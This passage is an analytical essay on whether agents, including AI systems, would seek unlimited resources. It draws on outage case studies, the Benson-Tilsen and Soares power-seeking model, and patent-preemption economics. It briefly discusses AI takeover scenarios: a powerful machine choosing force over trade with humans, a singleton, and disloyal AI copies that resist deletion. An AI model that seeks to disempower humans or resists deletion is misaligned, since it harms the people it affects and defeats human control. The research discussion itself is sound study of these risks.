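A risk-neutral agent would hardly care about the links if its loss were proportional to the number of nodes that toppled. Each grain that a node sheds has a 1 per cent chance of vanishing, and in the long run sand must leave as fast as it arrives. Each new grain therefore leads to 100 sheddings on average, or about 33 topplings, with or without a few links between the networks. The links mainly change how those topplings are grouped into cascades.

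Microsoft's email outage of 12 November 2026 began in a system designed to share load. According to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, automated failover moved work away from servers in trouble and overloaded servers that were still working. Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that more than 80 per cent of the servers in a key gateway stopped responding at the worst point, and that people in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour. The underlying bug had been running worldwide for more than three months but caused no trouble until traffic rose while fewer servers were available. The lack of trouble under light load was therefore poor evidence that the barriers between compartments would hold.

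Google's outage of 12 June 2025 reached every region, even though the company releases new software one region at a time to catch faults before they spread. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), a new piece of code had passed through every region without running, because it needed a certain kind of policy change to trigger it. When that change came, it contained blank fields that the code could not handle. Google manages customers' quotas globally, so its systems copied the faulty record to every region within seconds, and the software crashed in each one. BTW Media reports that the outage affected more than 50 services and lasted over seven hours, although most regions recovered within two.

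Google had separated its regions' software but not their data. A fault in shared data can reach every region at once, however many there are, so this kind of leak could bring back a best size if more regions also meant more chances of a bad record. One outage cannot show how fast that risk grows. Google says, in the copy of its report posted by Ventrata, that a switch for turning on the new code gradually would have exposed the fault in testing. Sending the policy change to one region at a time would also have confined the crash, though customers' quotas would have differed between regions for a while.

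## Resources held but not used, and the effect of rivals

Compartments let an agent put more units to work. An agent that can't build good compartments could still own more units than it uses. The owner of the overloaded workshop could accept the eleventh machine and leave it unplugged in the yard. It would earn nothing, but it would not strain the wiring, so the owner's yearly profit would stay at 950 instead of falling to 930.

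The best amount to use may therefore differ from the best amount to own. Under free disposal, an agent that owns n units can use any number m up to n and ignore the rest at no cost. The value of owning n units is then

W(n) = the highest V(m) for any m from 0 to n.

W(n) follows V(n) up to the best size and stays level after that. In the worked example, net value peaks at about 245,000 with 495,000 units in use and falls back to zero with 990,000. An agent that owns 990,000 units but uses only half of them still nets about 245,000. Because disposal is free, the agent would not mind being given another unit beyond the best size, but it would pay nothing for one.

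A rival can make the surplus attractive. *Denial value*, d, is what the agent gains each year because a rival does not have a particular unit, whether or not the agent uses it. Let h be the yearly cost of keeping a unit idle, and a the cost of acquiring it, spread over the years the agent expects to keep it. Once the agent has all the units it wants to use, it gains from acquiring another whenever

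d > h + a.

If these three figures stay constant, the agent wants either no idle units or as many as it can get. In the worked example, if d is 0.05, h is 0.02 and a is 0.01, each idle unit adds 0.02 a year, so the agent keeps acquiring without limit, although it never uses more than 505,000. This is slightly more than 495,000 because using a unit saves the cost of keeping it idle. If d were 0.02, the agent would want no idle units. A best size for use therefore limits an agent's acquisitions only if denial is worth little, or if idle units are expensive to get or keep.

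### A model in which resources never hurt

The best-known formal argument that agents would seize everything they can assumes free disposal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent splits its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. More resources in a region may allow more actions there, and the agent can always do nothing. An action may consume, return or produce resources. The agent scores each region by its final state and picks the plan with the highest total score.

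After each step,

new resources = resources left unallocated + resources returned by the regions.

In a region whose state makes no difference to the agent's score, a *cheap lunch* is a plan that always returns the resources the agent puts in and at some point produces extra ones. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but eventually generate more than that. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

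The first theorem is that if a best plan gains nothing from this region, adding a cheap lunch that needs only the plan's spare resources gives another best plan. The agent has at least as many resources at every step as before, so the rest of the plan can go ahead unchanged, and the region's new state doesn't affect the score. By the second theorem, if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, every best plan takes resources from the region. The third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region, provided that the region matters less to its score than what it would gain elsewhere.

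The first theorem establishes only a tie, but in the toy "Bit Universe" that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe, an agent can do strictly better by using resources from a region it doesn't value. Each region consists of bits set to 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, turning it into an X, to gain one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If those regions contain at least as many 0s as an unvalued region has bits, every best plan burns all the bits in the unvalued region, or all but one.

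Suppose the unvalued region has 1,000 bits and the others contain only ten 0s, so the agent needs ten units of energy. Its score is the same whether it burns the other 990 bits or leaves them alone. If storing a unit of energy carried even a tiny penalty, every best plan would leave them alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources "are never detrimental" because they can only add to an agent's freedom of action. This is true in their model because unallocated resources carry over to the next step in full and have no effect on any region. An agent with extra resources can therefore always copy the plan of an agent without them. The second condition fails in the overloaded workshop if the eleventh machine has to stay connected.

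The model allows for the cost of acquiring resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that this cost would rarely stop an agent from taking the Earth's resources, because each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. This is a reason to expect a, the acquisition cost, to be small compared with what the energy could do, but it is not evidence about h, the cost of keeping resources that the agent has no use for.

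Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticizes the model on different grounds. He finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat it badly. An agent that does care has to weigh one region against another, and the result depends on weights that its designers could set. If they gave the human region a high weight, the agent would move resources into it. This is a good objection to using the theorems to predict catastrophe, but it accepts the storage rule, under which an agent that moved everything into the human region would still want all the resources.

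W(n) is an instance of Sienicki and Sienicki's limited result that extra options cannot lower the best value an agent can attain if nothing else changes. Here the options are the different numbers of units the agent could use. The best value may stay the same, and a real system might not use the new options well. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's remark that a cost-free ability can't be harmful, simply because of what "cost-free" means. Tarsney replies that idealized results can still be informative, as theorems about free information are, although information is almost never free. He accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs, so one option will rarely include everything that another offers.

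### What idle stock costs

Some kinds of stock come close to free disposal. An agent can dispose of a machine by leaving it to rust in a field, and once the machine is beyond repair, a rival can't use it either. Decay is a problem mainly for an agent that hopes to use the stock later.

Other unused resources can damage what the agent is using. In the workshop where any fire burns down the building, an average of 36.6 out of 100 working machines survive a year. If the owner also stores 1,000 spare machines there, each with a tenth of the usual fire risk, the average falls to 13.5. Keeping the spares in a separate shed would solve this, but h would then have to include the cost of the shed and of guarding it.

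A hoard meant to keep resources from a rival can help the rival if it is stolen. Suppose someone buys 1,000 machines from 1,000 sellers to keep them from a competitor, and stores them all in one place. The competitor could then steal them all in one night, whereas before it would have had to find and pay every seller.

The owner can limit these costs by destroying what is not worth keeping. Suppose guarding an idle machine costs 5 a year and scrapping it costs 30 once. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, guarding it forever is like paying 100 now, so scrapping is cheaper. An unwanted machine then costs its owner at most 30, however dangerous it would be to keep. Beyond the best size, W(n) slopes gently downwards instead of staying level, so the agent again has a best amount to own if denial is worth nothing. If denial is valuable, the option to scrap gives the agent more reason to acquire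 machines, because it can keep them from its rivals forever without paying to store them.

Some resources are hard to scrap. For example, a disloyal copy of an AI might resist deletion, and the agent may not know which copies are disloyal.

### Buying a patent to keep it from a rival

Patents are well suited to denial because an unused patent doesn't burn or rust and courts do much of the guarding, so h is close to zero. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked whether a monopolist would pay more for a new patent than a challenger who needed it to enter the market. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* (Gilbert, 2006) describes their model, in which whoever spends the most on research wins the patent, so the contest works like an auction.

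The challenger would bid up to the extra profit it could make with the patent. The monopolist would bid up to the profit it would lose by sharing the market. Two competing firms usually earn less in total than one monopolist, so the monopolist can usually afford to bid more.

In a numerical example, the price of a product is 100 minus the number sold, and the monopolist can make each one for 60, earning a profit of 400 a year. A patented process would lower that cost. The challenger can enter only with the patent, and if it does, each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's. The table shows the most each firm would pay per year for the patent.

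| Unit cost with the new process | Challenger's highest bid | Monopolist's highest bid if it uses the process | Monopolist's highest bid if it leaves the process unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 215 | 281 | 240 |
| 40 | 711 | 856 | 356 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 400 |

The last column shows the value of denying the patent to the challenger. In the first row, this exceeds the challenger's bid, so the monopolist would buy the patent even if it didn't plan to use it. Using the process would add 41 a year to its profit, so it would leave the patent unused only if switching to the new process cost more than that. In the second row, the monopolist outbids the challenger only if it uses the process. In this market, buying a patent and not using it pays only if the process saves less than 4 per unit. In the third row, the new process is so much better that a firm using the old one can't compete. Gilbert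 calls such an invention drastic, and the monopolist and the challenger value it equally.

Norbäck and colleagues (2020) cite several later studies in which firms leave patents unused to keep out competitors or avoid losing business to them.

### When denial stops paying

The monopolist's advantage depends on conditions that Gilbert lists, and any of them could fail to hold for an agent trying to keep resources from its rivals.

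Buying a patent keeps the challenger out only if the challenger has no other way to enter. If either of two patents would let it in, the monopolist has to buy both. In the first row of the table, that would cost about 430 a year, while the protection would be worth 240, or 281 if the monopolist used one of the processes. Denial value is therefore not a fixed amount per unit. Buying one patent achieves almost nothing if the other is still for sale, just as seizing one asteroid achieves little if a rival can mine another.

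The monopolist must also have no existing competitors. John Vickers showed in 1985 that when several firms already compete and the invention is a small improvement, a newcomer would outbid each of them, because an incumbent that bought the patent would also be paying to protect the others. In the market above, suppose the invention saves almost nothing but lets another firm enter. Keeping that firm out is worth 222 a year to a single incumbent, while entry is worth 178 to the challenger. With two incumbents, keeping a third firm out is worth only 78 to each of them, while entry is worth 100.

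An incumbent can reliably block a rival by patenting first only if spending the most practically guarantees the patent. Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984) assumes instead that research may fail, and concludes that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. An incumbent that succeeds partly replaces its own existing profits, so it gains less from hurrying. Gilbert adds that the result depends on how good the invention is. When the old technology remains a close substitute, he finds plausible examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the challenger. Shelving a patent is also most likely to be profitable in these cases.

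Finally, the two sides must be unable to make a deal afterwards. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argues that if firms can sell patents to each other, preemptive patenting never occurs. The firm that is better at research wins the race, and one of the two then buys the other's patent. In the first row of the table, the firms would earn about 376 between them as competitors but 441 as a monopoly using the new process, so a sale would give them another 65 to share. The ability to sell patents removes the wasteful race, but one firm still ends up in control of the market. Salant sees no more reason to expect that firm to be the old monopolist than the newcomer.

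Even where denial works, an agent may need only enough of it to stay ahead. Gilbert describes other patent-race models in which past research counts towards success. A firm that is far enough ahead can guarantee a win, so its rivals give up. He compares this firm to the leading boat in a race, which can block the wind of the boats behind without raising more sail. For such a firm, d falls to about zero once its lead is safe.

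An agent with no rivals gains nothing by keeping resources from others. Bostrom's singleton would therefore have no such reason to hoard, unless it thought a disloyal copy or a later arrival might use what it left behind.

### Provoking a response

Taking resources can turn a neighbour into an enemy. The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent little of this, because each region changes only in response to its own state and the agent's action there. A rival in one region therefore can't retaliate for what the agent does in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model handles other agents only if the agent can predict the results of its actions in the regions where those others live.

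Their model does imply that an agent would trade when trade gains it more than force would. They think trade with humans is more likely than force for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but not for one with a decisive advantage. Fear of retaliation would therefore mainly restrain agents with strong rivals, which are also the agents that gain most from keeping resources from rivals.

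Removing all rivals also has a drawback. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to deal with. An agent that gained a lot from trade would have to subtract that gain from d.

### Larger prizes

Holdings may attract attack simply because they are worth taking. Imagine a raider who finds out each year what an attack would cost. The cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of a million units, and the raider attacks if the prize is worth more. A successful attack takes everything, and every attack succeeds. An agent with n units then faces an attack with a probability of n/1,000,000, and its expected loss is

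n²/1,000,000.

Expected loss grows faster than the holding because doubling the holding doubles both the chance of an attack and the amount at stake. The agent keeps the most on average, 250,000 units, when it holds 500,000. If it holds a million, it is certain to lose everything.

The result changes if the raider can carry off only 80 per cent. The average amount kept then peaks at about 391,000 units, when the agent holds 781,000, and falls to 250,000 at a holding of 1.25 million, where an attack becomes certain. Beyond that point the probability can't rise, so the agent keeps a fifth of each new unit. Above 1.95 million units it keeps more than at the earlier peak, so there is no best size. If raiders can take half or less, the average amount kept never falls as holdings grow. A risk of attack that rises with holdings therefore creates a lasting best size only if an attack takes nearly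 everything, attacks keep getting more frequent, or defence costs too much.

Compartments also help here if a raider has to attack each one separately. The prize for each attack is then the contents of one compartment, however many the agent owns.

### Longer borders

Larger holdings can cost less to defend per unit. A circular territory of 100 square kilometres has a border of about 35 kilometres, and one of 10,000 square kilometres has a border of about 354. If guards cost the same per kilometre of border, the larger territory costs ten times as much to protect but has a hundred times the area. In general, the border grows as the square root of the area, so the cost per square kilometre falls as the territory grows. The surface of a ball of matter in space grows as the two-thirds power of its volume, so protection per unit of volume also gets cheaper as the ball grows.

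This assumes that each kilometre needs the same number of guards. A richer territory may attract stronger attackers, who can choose where to strike. If the guards needed per kilometre grow in proportion to the area, n, the total cost grows as

n × √n = n^1.5,

which is superlinear. The cost of defence is proportional to holdings if the guards needed per kilometre grow as the square root of area, and protection gets cheaper with size only if they grow more slowly than that. A reserve that can rush to any point saves guards, but it has further to travel in a larger territory.

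Separation limits the spread of internal failures but makes borders longer. If the owner splits the 10,000 square kilometres into 100 separate circles, their combined border is about 3,545 kilometres instead of 354. An agent may therefore have to choose between protecting its units from one another and protecting them from outsiders. The geometry is also of little use for computers on a network, where an attacker may be able to reach any machine directly. If every machine needs its own defences, the cost is proportional to the number of machines.

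An idle unit adds as much to the prize for rivals as a working one, so the risk of attack can limit a hoard even when each unit in it has a positive denial value. In the earlier example, d was 0.05, h was 0.02 and a was 0.01, and the agent wanted to own as much as possible. Now suppose rivals have a yearly chance of n in 20 million of attacking, out of greed or alarm. A successful attack wipes out that year's income from working units and that year's denial value, but the agent still pays for storage and acquisition. The agent then does best with about 1.55 million units, using about 506,000 and leaving the rest idle. If the chance of attack is twice as high at every size, the agent keeps no idle units, because each one would reduce the expected income from working units by about 0.025 a year, which is more than the 0.02 it adds after storage and acquisition.
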